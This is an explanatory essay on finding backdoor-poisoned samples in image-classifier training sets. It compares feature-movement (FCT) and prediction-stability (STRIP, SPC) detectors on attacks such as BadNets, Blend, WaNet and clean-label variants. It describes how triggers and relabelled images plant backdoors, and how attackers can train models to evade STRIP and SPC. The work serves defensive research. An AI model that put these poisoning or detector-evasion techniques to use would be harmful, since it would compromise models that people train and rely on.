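# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training samples by how they respond to input transformations

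## Backdoor poisoning and the task of finding the poisoned samples

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an image classifier output a class the attacker chose in advance (the target class) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in the image. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds doctored images to the training data without directly altering the model, and whoever trains on that data unknowingly creates the backdoor. This is fairly easy to do because people who train image models often get their data from third parties.

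The obvious remedy is to find and remove the poisoned images, but the defender may have tens of thousands of images to search and no description of what to look for. In one family of defences, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, alters each image slightly (by rotating, shifting or brightening it), and measures how the model's response changes. How well this works for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target class depends a good deal on which alteration they choose and which response they measure.

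### One image, from trigger to backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first of these attacks, and it is still the easiest to follow. For example, an attacker starts with a photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker stamps a small black-and-white pattern, the trigger, into one corner and changes the label from "truck" to "bird", the target class. The attacker does the same to some images of cats, ships and frogs. A training sample that carries the trigger and is labeled with the target class is called a poisoned sample.

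During training, the network adjusts its weights until its predictions match the labels. Nothing about the truck supports the label "bird", and thousands of correctly labelled trucks count against it. The corner pattern is the only thing the mislabelled truck shares with the mislabelled cats and ships, so "pattern, therefore bird" is the simplest rule that fits them all. Networks usually learn such rules early. In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the training loss mostly falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. BadNets was sometimes an exception, and they guess that the random changes routinely made to training images damage so small a patch.

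The finished model labels a clean image of a truck correctly, but with the pattern in the corner it labels the truck, or almost any other image, a bird. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, backdoored models had an error rate on clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained model's, and they failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The small loss of accuracy on clean digits is worrying because a user who tests the model on ordinary held-out images will see nothing wrong.

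Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the whole training process. Filtering is meant for a weaker attacker, who controls only part of the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that this is enough, even if the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. When they added about 50 images to a face-recognition set of roughly 600,000, the model identified over 90% of triggered inputs as the target person. The defender has the poisoned set and full control of training, but doesn't know which samples are poisoned and, in stricter versions of the problem, has no images known to be clean.

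### Wrong labels and right ones

The truck labelled "bird" is an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to samples of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that a simple filter can exploit this weakness. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and ranked the images by how little probability it assigned to their labels. The 300 images with the least probable labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one on average.

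A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. But the model can then classify these images by their ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, it succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one choice of target class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. They then made the poisoned images slightly harder to recognise, so that the model would rely on the trigger.

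Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, left the images recognisable but had to poison a large share of the target class. With the digit 4 as the target, their attack worked on 23% of triggered test digits when they poisoned 20% of that class, and on 67% when they poisoned 30%.

Poisoning rates cause a lot of confusion because they can be a share of the whole training set or only of the classes the attacker may draw from. *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack, needs 0.5% of the target class, which is 0.05% of the training set. This is 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10.

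CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. A dirty-label attacker who poisons 10% of the nine non-target classes produces 4,500 poisoned samples, or 9% of the training set. If the target class is "bird", that label then covers 5,000 real birds and 4,500 mislabeled images. A clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of the target class produces only 500 poisoned samples, or 1% of the training set, and the labels don't help to find them because they are correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dirty-label poison as often the easiest kind to detect.

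### The attacks that defences face

Tests of these defences often use BadNets and the two clean-label attacks above, usually abbreviated CL (Turner and colleagues) and SIG (Barni and colleagues). Several other attacks also recur. Blend comes from the face-recognition study by Chen, Liu and colleagues. *WaNet* (2021) bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, a change that networks detect well but people tend to miss. SSBA, also written ISSBA, comes from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) and gives each poisoned image its own trigger. Qi, Xie and colleagues designed Adap-Blend to evade a whole class of filters, and introduced it in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022).

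| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Does it vary between samples? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small visible patch, usually in a corner | No | Dirty |
| Trojan | Small visible patch | No | Dirty |
| Blend | One picture or pattern, such as Hello Kitty, laid faintly over the whole image | No | Dirty |
| SIG | Faint stripes over the whole image, following a sine wave | No | Clean |
| CL | Small pattern in one or more corners of a hard-to-recognise image | No | Clean |
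| WaNet | Slight, smooth warping of the whole image | The warp is fixed, but the pixels it changes depend on the image | Dirty |
| SSBA / ISSBA | Invisible pattern spread over the whole image | Yes | Dirty |
| Adap-Blend | Parts of a faint overlay | Yes, different samples carry different parts | Dirty, though some triggered images keep their true label |

Two of these attacks, Trojan and WaNet, fit the data-only threat model awkwardly. Wu and colleagues, in BackdoorBench, list both among the attacks in which the attacker also controls training. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, include Trojan in their data-poisoning tests but treat WaNet as out of scope.

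### Filtering a training set, and grading the filter

Defenders can look for triggers in the training set or in queries to a deployed model, and results from one setting don't automatically carry over to the other. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish the two by their inputs and outputs. A training-set filter takes a whole dataset and splits it into a cleaned part and a suspicious part, while an input screen takes a single query and classifies it as clean or suspicious.

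Unlike a screen that checks queries to a deployed model, a filter for training data has access to every sample with its label, can compare samples with one another, and can run for hours. The screen has to decide while the user waits, and its false alarms turn away legitimate queries. A filter's false alarms only waste training data. Its misses are more serious, because the poisoned samples it overlooks are used in the next round of training. Many filters also need a trained model to evaluate samples, so the defender first trains one on the poisoned set and then uses that backdoored model to look for the poisoned samples.

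Researchers evaluate the final model with two metrics. ACC is its accuracy on clean test images. ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered test images that it classifies as the target class. Turner and colleagues count only test images from other classes, which leaves 9,000 images on CIFAR-10. If the target class is "bird", a triggered bird classified as "bird" isn't evidence that the attack worked. A successful defence keeps ACC high and brings ASR close to zero. A low ASR doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly, because a triggered truck classified as "ship" still counts as a success for the defence.

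Other measures grade the sorting itself. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Poison precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned, and clean precision is the share of samples sorted as clean that really are clean. These come apart badly when poison is rare. Suppose a filter flags 90% of the poisoned samples and 5% of the clean ones:

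| | Dirty-label (4,500 poisoned) | Clean-label (500 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples flagged | 4,050 | 450 |
| Clean samples flagged | 2,275 | 2,475 |
| Poison precision | 64% | 15% |
| Poisoned samples missed | 450 | 50 |
| Clean precision | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The same filter looks respectable in one column and poor in the other because clean samples heavily outnumber poisoned ones. Clean precision is the misleading figure, since a filter that flags nothing would score 91% on the dirty-label set and 99% on the clean-label set. Missing 50 poisoned samples may still leave enough to plant a backdoor, as about 50 were enough for the face-recognition models and *Narcissus* would need only 25 on a set of this size.

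Most filters compute a score for each sample and then apply a threshold. AUROC measures the quality of the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't help set the threshold, which a defender with no labelled examples of poison has to guess. AUROC also treats a high score as a sign of poison. If poisoned samples score low, a very informative score can have an AUROC of 0.1, and flipping its sign raises this to 0.9. A defender who doesn't know whether poisoned samples score high or low may throw out clean data and keep the poison.

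### What poisoned samples look like inside the network

A classifier consists of a feature extractor and a final layer. The feature extractor, which is the larger part, turns an image x into a vector f(x), called the feature representation. In the common ResNet-18 network, this vector has 512 entries. The final layer uses f(x) to compute a score for each class. If the network treats two images as similar, their vectors are close together, even if their pixels differ.

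A backdoored model tends to place poisoned samples near each other in its feature space. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 under BadNets and the label-consistent attack. They plotted the feature representations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. Under both attacks, the poisoned samples formed their own cluster. When the researchers trained on the same images without labels, the cluster disappeared and each poisoned sample lay near images of its true class.

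A t-SNE map distorts distances, so the exact shape of a cluster doesn't mean much. The comparison is still good evidence, since the images were the same in both runs and whether they clustered depended on the training method. Huang and colleagues conclude that supervised training is mostly responsible because it lets the network learn features of the trigger, group the poisoned samples together and tie them to the target label. I find the clean-label result more striking, because the poisoned and clean images both show birds and still end up apart.

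Qi and colleagues found the same separation across a wide range of attacks and offer two explanations. The trigger has to override everything else in the image, so the network may give it an unusually strong signal. Or the network may have learned recognising objects and recognising the trigger as two unrelated tasks, which it need not represent alike. Neither explanation makes separation inevitable, and the Adap-Blend attack evaded existing filters that look for separate clusters by forcing the network to weigh the object along with the trigger.

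Even where the cluster exists, the defender has to work out which group is poisoned. Relative size is one clue, but it is a weak one in the dirty-label example, where the "bird" label covers groups of 5,000 and 4,500 samples.

Poisoned samples show many different objects, yet their feature representations f(x) cluster together and hardly reflect those objects. Chen, Wu and Wang suspected that the model had overfitted to the trigger, which varies far less than the objects do. If so, disturbing the trigger should change f(x). When they rotated the images, the cluster broke up. The poisoned samples moved close to the classes their objects came from, and moved much further than the clean samples did. They called their measure of this movement feature consistency towards transformations (FCT). A separate line of work uses scaled prediction consistency (SPC), which counts how often the predicted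 label stays the same as the image is brightened.

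## How far features move: the FCT measure

FCT puts a number on how far an image's feature representation moves when a defender alters the image. For an image x, a transformation τ such as a rotation, and a feature extractor f, Chen and colleagues define it as

FCT(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

To compute FCT, the defender runs the network on the original image and on the altered one, subtracts one feature vector from the other, and adds up the squares of the entries. In a ResNet-18 this is a sum of 512 squares. FCT is therefore a distance. It is zero when the features don't move and grows as they move further. The name, "feature consistency towards transformations", can be misleading because a higher value means the features are less consistent.

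The FCT formula doesn't use the label. Once the network is trained, a truck labelled "bird" gets the same score as it would if it were labelled "truck". So if FCT picks out poisoned samples, it can only be because training on the wrong labels changed the network.

The score also has no natural unit. Tripling every feature would multiply every score by nine, so a score of 40 is informative only when compared with the scores the same network gives to other images.

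### Scoring a suspect training set

The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect set, including the poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues train for only 2 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 200 when they need a finished model. They report that 2 epochs are enough because the training ASR, the share of poisoned training samples that the network assigns to the target class, is already above 90%. The network has learned the backdoor by this stage, though it still has a lot to learn about ordinary images.

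People usually train image models on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the training images, a practice called augmentation. Chen and colleagues leave it out at this stage because it would make the backdoor harder to implant. Augmentation would probably also make poisoned samples harder to detect. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that shrinking triggered test images by 4 pixels and padding them back to full size cut the ASR of an ordinary BadNets attack on a VGG-19 network to 1.6%. When they had randomly flipped and shrunk the images during training, the ASR stayed at 100%. A defender who rotated the images during training would presumably teach the network to recognise the trigger at any angle, so rotating the images afterwards would reveal much less.

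After these 2 epochs, the defender fine-tunes the network for a few more epochs on a loss that pushes the classes apart. The paper describes this step only in its appendix, so a filter built from the main text alone will work on dirty-label attacks but fail on clean-label ones.

Chen and colleagues then transform each image by rotating it by a random angle of less than 180 degrees and shifting it horizontally and vertically. Other transformations can work much less well. The defender computes FCT for every sample, which on CIFAR-10 means running 50,000 originals and 50,000 altered copies through the network. The defender then sorts the samples by score, taking those with the lowest scores as the best candidates for clean data and those with the highest as the best candidates for poison.

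The short training run relies on the network learning the trigger quickly, which doesn't happen for some attacks. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the first ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10 under several versions of BadNets and WaNet. When the attack had a single target class, the ASR rose quickly towards 100%. The ASR stayed below the accuracy on clean images for all-to-all attacks, in which the attacker relabels each poisoned sample as the next class in the list, and for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker gives it a random label. For the untargeted attacks, it was close to zero. After 2 epochs of such training, the network may have hardly any backdoor, and the defender would then have no particular reason to expect poisoned samples to score high.

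This doesn't always make FCT fail. Chen and colleagues tested an all-to-all version of BadNets, and their repair method, which relies on FCT to find poisoned samples, cut the attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 0.56%. None of the eight attacks they tested was untargeted.

### Why poisoned samples should move further

Chen and colleagues' argument that poisoned samples should get high scores has roughly these steps:

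1. Triggers differ much less from one poisoned sample to the next than the objects do, so the model overfits to the trigger.
2. The trigger therefore dominates the feature representation, and the object hardly affects it.
3. The transformation damages the trigger.
4. Without an intact trigger, the features fall back towards those of the object's true class.
5. In a dirty-label attack the true class is far from the poisoned cluster, so the movement is large.

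The clusters that Huang and colleagues found are good evidence that the trigger dominates the features. Li and colleagues came to a similar view using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. On triggered images, the important pixels lay mainly on the trigger, and the outline of the object barely showed up.

Why the trigger dominates is less clear, and the overfitting explanation is still a conjecture. Chen and colleagues consider it verified because the poisoned cluster broke up when they rotated the images. The break-up is good evidence that the trigger was holding the cluster together, but not of how the trigger came to have this effect. The cluster should break up in the same way under either of Qi and colleagues' two accounts (a very strong trigger signal, or a separately learned task). Telling the accounts apart would require varying how much the trigger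 differs between samples and checking whether FCT changes with it. Chen and colleagues' plots can't do this because they compare poisoned samples with clean ones under a given attack.

SSBA gives every poisoned image its own trigger, so if low trigger variety were essential, FCT should work poorly against it. Yet on a subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, Chen and colleagues' repair method cut the ASR of SSBA from 99.64% to 0.09%. Variety may matter less than they suppose, or the triggers may differ in their pixels but produce much the same features inside the network.

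For a defender who only wants to find poison, the reason the trigger dominates matters mainly when an attacker tries to weaken that dominance. Qi and colleagues' Adap-Blend attack does this by making the network weigh the object as well as the trigger. If Chen and colleagues' argument is right, damaging the trigger should then move the features less, and FCT should become a weaker signal. Their experiments didn't include this attack.

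The clearest evidence that transformations damage the trigger comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues moved only the trigger. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 after poisoning a quarter of the training set with a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. When they shifted the square by 2 or 3 pixels on test images, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. By simple geometry, rotating a 32-by-32 image by 10 degrees moves a patch in that corner by about 3.6 pixels, and most of the random rotations used to compute FCT are much larger than that.

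How much a transformation weakens an attack depends on the trigger, however. Flipping the image left to right cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to about 1% but barely changed that of the label-consistent attack, which stayed at 95.7% because its trigger is symmetrical. These results also concern predicted labels on test images, whereas FCT measures how far features move in training images. If a trigger stops working, a large movement is likely but not confirmed.

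In Chen and colleagues' t-SNE plot, the features of triggered images returned to their true classes once the trigger was broken. Li and colleagues found something similar by tracing the paths through the network that contributed most to each prediction and comparing them layer by layer. The paths of triggered images closely resembled those of clean images only after transformation. The network also went back to predicting the true classes, and the saliency maps now highlighted the object's structure.

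Li and colleagues used gentle changes on fully trained networks, so it's not clear that a network trained for 2 epochs on upright trucks will place an upside-down truck among the other trucks. But FCT doesn't need a poisoned sample to land in exactly the right place, only to move further than clean samples do.

Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of the FCT scores, computed in the original feature space, to show how far the samples move, which the t-SNE plot can't do. Under BadNets and Blend, the clean and poisoned samples have clearly different distributions, with the poisoned ones at higher scores. The same pattern appears under Trojan and under Blend with a second overlay image. These histograms are the most direct evidence that FCT works on dirty-label attacks, and this evidence holds even if the overfitting explanation is wrong.

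The all-to-all attack suggests that the trigger may not need to dominate completely for the argument to hold. In this attack, a triggered truck and a triggered cat must get different labels, so the network's output has to depend on the object as well as the trigger. But the truck's features must still be close enough to its false class for the network to output that label, so they move a long way back when a transformation breaks the trigger. On this reading, a high score mainly requires a large distance between where the trigger puts a sample's features and where the object alone would put them.

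FCT takes f(x) from the last layer before classification, so it captures this distance only if it shows up in that layer. Hou and colleagues found that poisoned and clean samples separate in different layers under different attacks. They also found that methods that use only the final hidden layer are less effective, particularly against all-to-all and untargeted attacks.

### A worked example with invented numbers

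Suppose that a network describes each image with two numbers instead of 512, so that every feature representation is a point on a sheet of paper. All the coordinates here are invented. Clean trucks lie around (0, 10) and clean birds around (9, 1). The target class is "bird", and the poisoned samples cluster around (10, 0), right beside the clean birds. The defender rotates three of the images:

| Sample | Features before | Features after | Calculation | FCT |
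|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with trigger, labelled "bird" (dirty-label poison) | (10, 0) | (1, 9) | 9² + 9² | 162 |
| Truck without trigger, labelled "truck" (clean) | (0, 10) | (1, 8) | 1² + 2² | 5 |
| Bird with trigger, labelled "bird" (clean-label poison) | (10, 0) | (9, 1) | 1² + 1² | 2 |

The poisoned truck starts among the other poisoned samples because of its trigger. Rotation breaks the trigger, so the network responds to the truck itself, and the point moves across almost the whole sheet. The clean truck has no trigger, so it moves only as much as rotation would move any truck. Its score is about a thirtieth of the poisoned truck's, so nearly any threshold would separate them.

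Squaring exaggerates the gap but doesn't change the order. In plain distance, the poisoned truck moves 12.7 units and the clean truck 2.2.

As with the poisoned truck, the transformation removes the poisoned bird's trigger, and the network relies on the object instead. But clean birds are right next to the poisoned cluster, so the point hardly moves. Its score of 2 ranks it as cleaner than the clean truck, and a defender who kept the samples with the lowest scores would keep it in the training set.

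Before fine-tuning, the scores of poisoned and clean samples overlapped in Chen and colleagues' histograms for SIG and CL, the two clean-label attacks they tried. Neither end of the ranking would have been much use, so a defender could not just reverse it. Clean-label poison does not reliably score low, and the poisoned bird scores below the clean truck only because of the numbers invented for the example.

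### Clean-label attacks and the intra-class loss

Features crowd around the target class because of the labels. To output "bird" for two images, the network has to give them features that its final layer can classify the same way. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) say that backdoored models commonly map the clean and poisoned samples of the target class to similar areas. They therefore based their detector on the gradients of the features, hoping that clean and poisoned images, which start out so different, would reach the same area from different directions.

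This can be consistent with the separate clusters that Huang and colleagues saw under the label-consistent attack, because two clusters can be distinct and still close together. A plot of the target class alone could show a clear gap between poisoned and clean birds, even if the gap is tiny compared with the distance from birds to trucks. The features of a poisoned bird in a clean-label attack only have to cross that gap, whereas those of a poisoned truck in a dirty-label attack have to move all the way back to the trucks.

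Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by widening the gap between the poisoned samples and the target class's clean samples, measured as the squared distance between the two groups' average feature representations. In a network with a clean-label backdoor, this distance was 0.25. They then fine-tuned the network for 5 epochs on a loss that pushed the centre of the poisoned cluster away from the centres of the clean classes, and the distance rose to 17.19. When they recomputed FCT, it separated the clean and poisoned samples well.

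This is stronger evidence than a plot because they changed the suspected cause and the effect followed. Fine-tuning may also have changed other things about the network, but closeness to the true class is still the obvious explanation for the failure.

It isn't a usable defence, though, because the loss requires knowing which samples are poisoned, and that is what the defender is trying to find out. So Chen and colleagues replaced it with a loss that needs only the labels in the suspect set, the intra-class loss:

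L = (1/N²) · Σ (cᵢ · cⱼ) / (‖cᵢ‖ ‖cⱼ‖), summed over all pairs of classes with i ≠ j

Here N is the number of classes and cᵢ is the centre of class i, the average of f(x) over all samples with that label, poisoned or not. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two class centres, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the sum has 90 terms, with each pair of classes counted twice. Minimising the loss turns the class centres away from one another. The name is confusing because the formula compares different classes and does not measure the spread within a class.

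With this loss, the squared distance between the poisoned and clean clusters rose from 0.25 to 4.96. Chen and colleagues reached 17.19 when they knew which samples were poisoned.

It isn't clear why the intra-class loss widens this gap. Under a clean-label attack, the clean and poisoned birds carry the same label, so both contribute to the same class centre, and no term in the formula pushes them apart. Chen and colleagues present the effect as an empirical finding. One possible explanation is that the loss rewards whatever distinguishes the "bird" label from the other nine. Real birds share backgrounds, colours and shapes with aeroplanes and other classes, while the trigger appears under no other label. Fine-tuning might then strengthen the trigger's influence on the features and move the poisoned samples away from the clean birds. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the explanation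 doesn't guarantee that the gap will widen as much under a new attack.

The distances also need careful interpretation because FCT has no fixed scale. The cosine in the loss depends only on direction, so fine-tuning could make all the features longer. That would widen the gap between the clusters, but it would also raise the clean samples' scores, so detection would not improve. The histograms show that after fine-tuning, clean and poisoned samples separate under both SIG and CL, and the separation for dirty-label attacks is even clearer than before.

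In the toy example, suppose that fine-tuning moves the clean birds from (9, 1) to (6, 4) and leaves the poisoned cluster at (10, 0). A poisoned bird that moves to the clean birds' position when transformed then scores 4² + 4² = 32. If the clean truck still scores 5, the poisoned bird now ranks above it, as it should. These numbers are also invented.

The appendix gives the fine-tuning length as 5 epochs where it describes the loss and reports the distances, but as 10 where it lists the parameter settings, and it doesn't explain the difference. The 4.96 figure appears with the 5-epoch description, so a defender who follows the listed settings may get a different gap.

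## Whether the predicted label survives: STRIP, SPC and MSPC

FCT treats an image as suspicious if its features change a lot under rotation and translation. Another group of detectors overlays a second image on the input, or brightens the input, and treats it as suspicious if the network's prediction stays the same. The two approaches are compatible because rotation tends to break a trigger, while an overlay or brightening often leaves it working.

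Predictions are also easier to get than features, because a defender can get a label just by querying the model but needs access to the network's internals to compute FCT. The two older methods, STRIP and SPC, were first developed to screen inputs to deployed models, so their original results come from triggered test images.

### Overlaying other images: STRIP

A useful trigger works on almost any image, so it should also work on a badly damaged one. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector on this idea. Its example is a network that classifies handwritten digits, with "7" as the target class and a small square in the corner as the trigger. The defender takes a clean 8 and blends it in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The network's predictions for the four blends vary widely. When the same 8 carries the square, the network labels all four blends "7".

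In the full method, the defender blends each input with N = 100 clean images held back for the purpose, runs the 100 copies through the network and computes the average entropy of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i for copy n. H is zero if the network assigns all the probability to a single class for each copy. With ten classes, H can't exceed about 3.3, which it reaches when the network assigns every class the same probability for every copy. A low H is a sign of a trigger.

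H averages the uncertainty within each copy's prediction. It doesn't measure whether the copies agree, so it differs slightly from Gao and colleagues' description of it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If a network confidently predicted "5" for one copy and "3" for the next, H would be near zero, as it would for an image with a trigger. The method works because a blend of two clean images usually leaves the probability spread over several classes, while a trigger concentrates it on one.

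To set the threshold, the defender computes H for clean images, assumes the values follow a normal distribution and picks the point that would wrongly flag, say, 1% of clean images. This requires clean images but no poisoned ones.

On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images with either of two triggers, even when its threshold wrongly flagged only 0.5% of clean images. With one of the triggers, every clean image had an entropy of at least 0.029, and every triggered image had an entropy below 0.00000001. STRIP did worst with the square trigger on handwritten digits, where it had to wrongly flag 3% of clean digits to miss fewer than 1% of triggered ones. It also caught every image with a faint Hello Kitty overlay.

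All these triggers work on any image. Gao and colleagues say that STRIP isn't effective against source-specific triggers, which work only on images of certain classes. With such a trigger, the network's prediction also depends on the object, so damaging the object can change the prediction.

An attacker can also train the network to pass the test. Gao and colleagues tried this by blending each of 600 poisoned samples with 10 clean images, giving the 6,000 blends random labels and adding them to the training set. The attack still succeeded on 99.95% of triggered images, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped. But the clean images now had entropies above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a careful defender would notice that something was wrong with the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to retrain a model that keeps both sets of entropies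 close to their normal values, though the share of triggered images misclassified as intended fell from 99.97% to 95.16%. This method requires control of the model, whereas blending requires only access to the data.

### Brightening the image: SPC

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, proposed a test that needs neither clean images nor probabilities. The defender multiplies every pixel by a number and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and any product above 1 goes back to 1, which is called clipping. Scaled prediction consistency is the share of brightened copies that keep the label:

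SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σ 1[C(n·x) = C(x)], summed over all n in S

C(x) is the label the network predicts for x, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two labels agree and 0 when they don't. S is the set of multipliers, for example {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}. With five multipliers, SPC can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The defender flags an image if its SPC is above a chosen threshold.

The truck with the black-and-white corner pattern shows why this can work. A white pixel in the pattern has the value 1.0. Multiplying it by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 gives a number above 1, which clipping returns to 1.0. A black pixel stays at 0 whatever the multiplier. So the pattern is unchanged in all five copies, and if the network relies on the pattern, it will label all five "bird" and SPC will be 5/5, or 1.

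A clean image of a truck has no such pattern to keep the prediction the same. Every pixel above one third is white in the first copy, and every pixel above 0.2 is white in the second. If the network still recognises the truck at a multiplier of 3 but changes its prediction for the other four copies, SPC is 1/5, or 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two images.

Guo and colleagues checked that the backdoor was responsible for this stability by brightening clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images and feeding them to networks with and without a backdoor. In the network without a backdoor, confidence in the original label fell for both kinds of image. In the backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. So even when a trigger's pixels survive brightening, confidence stays stable only if the network has learned to rely on the trigger.

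### How well SPC detects triggered test images

Guo and colleagues tested SPC against six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5–10% of the training set poisoned. Two of the attacks are new here. PhysicalBA is a patch attack designed to keep working when the trigger's position and appearance change. TUAP is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, computed to push any image towards the target class. The table gives the AUROC for each, with SPC in the version that uses no clean data:

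| Attack | SPC | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| CL | 0.947 | 0.941 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.671 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.475 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.498 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.758 |

STRIP and SPC perform almost equally well on the three patch attacks. SPC's advantage comes from TUAP, WaNet and ISSBA, whose triggers spread over the entire image. STRIP does no better than chance on WaNet and ISSBA, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the assumption, shared by STRIP and similar methods, that a trigger is static or looks the same in every image. SPC also does better on source-specific triggers, scoring 0.971 to STRIP's 0.617.

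Images from some classes keep their predicted labels under brightening more often than others, so Guo and colleagues also tried correcting each score for its predicted class, using 100 clean images per class. This raised the average only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933. The choice of transformation matters much more. When they replaced brightening with random noise, the average fell to 0.724, and the results on both WaNet and ISSBA dropped below 0.5.

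SPC is cheap too. Scoring 50,000 training images takes 250,000 brightened copies, compared with 5 million blends for STRIP at its standard setting.

SPC did less well in later tests. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rival detector that amplifies the network's parameters instead of the pixels. It reports an AUROC of 0.672 for SPC on WaNet, compared with the original 0.918, and 0.644 on Blend, which Guo and colleagues had left out.

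They also found that, across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, SPC wrongly flagged between 54% and 94% of the clean images in the target class, compared with 19–29% in the other classes. An overall AUROC can hide this difference. A defender using SPC as a filter could discard most of the clean images in the target class along with the poisoned ones.

Uneven class sizes can make false alarms more common. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a BadNets attack on handwritten digits and shrank nine of the ten classes. When the large class had twice as many images as each small one, SPC wrongly flagged 17.5% of the clean samples. At a hundred times as many, it wrongly flagged 84.3%, and at two hundred times, it found almost none of the poisoned samples. Guo and colleagues had already warned that SPC may fail on simple tasks like this one, probably because networks also overfit to the clean images.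 The effect may therefore be smaller on photographs.

Low poisoning rates also weaken the signal somewhat. With 0.4% of the training set poisoned, fewer than 70% of triggered test images were classified as the target label. SPC's AUROC was still above 0.95 for those images and above 0.8 for all triggered images. An attacker who controls training can lower SPC's AUROC to 0.467 by penalising the network whenever a brightened triggered image keeps the target label, but small random noise then disables the backdoor.

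### The theorem behind SPC

Guo and colleagues support SPC with a theorem, which replaces the neural network with a simpler model called kernel regression. In this model every training sample votes for its own label, and nearby samples get more weight. The score of the target class t for an image x is

φₜ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) over samples labelled t, divided by Σ K(x, xᵢ) over all samples

where K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) for some positive γ. The weight falls quickly as the distance between the two images grows.

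The proof pairs each poisoned sample with a clean one that is identical outside the trigger region. A new triggered image shares the trigger with the poisoned member of each pair and is therefore closer to it, so the poisoned samples have more total weight. If there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones, the target class gets more than half the vote. Guo and colleagues then argue, with an approximation, that the same ordering holds after multiplying the triggered image by any n ≥ 1, so the predicted label remains the target class.

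The proof is seriously limited by its requirement of equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, which means that about 50% of the training set is poisoned. In the experiments, only 5–10% was. At 10% there are nine clean samples for every poisoned one, so pairing them no longer determines the outcome of the vote. Guo and colleagues say the result also covers networks that overfit to the poison. This is plausible, and may well be the real reason SPC works, but the proof doesn't establish it.

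The theorem also leaves out clipping, so it doesn't cover cases where brightening turns half the image white. It also assumes that the trigger is pasted or blended into the image through a fixed mask. SPC's largest gains over STRIP are on WaNet and ISSBA, which don't add triggers this way. SPC does badly on Blend, even though Blend meets the assumption. The theorem is better taken as an illustration of how a trigger could keep the predicted label from changing than as an explanation of the test results.

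### Where brightening goes wrong

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao et al., 2024) tested SPC as a way to clean a training set, using the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, SPC's AUROC was 0.832 for BadNets and 0.503 for Blend. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 12.7% of the samples poisoned by Blend and 18.3% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random.

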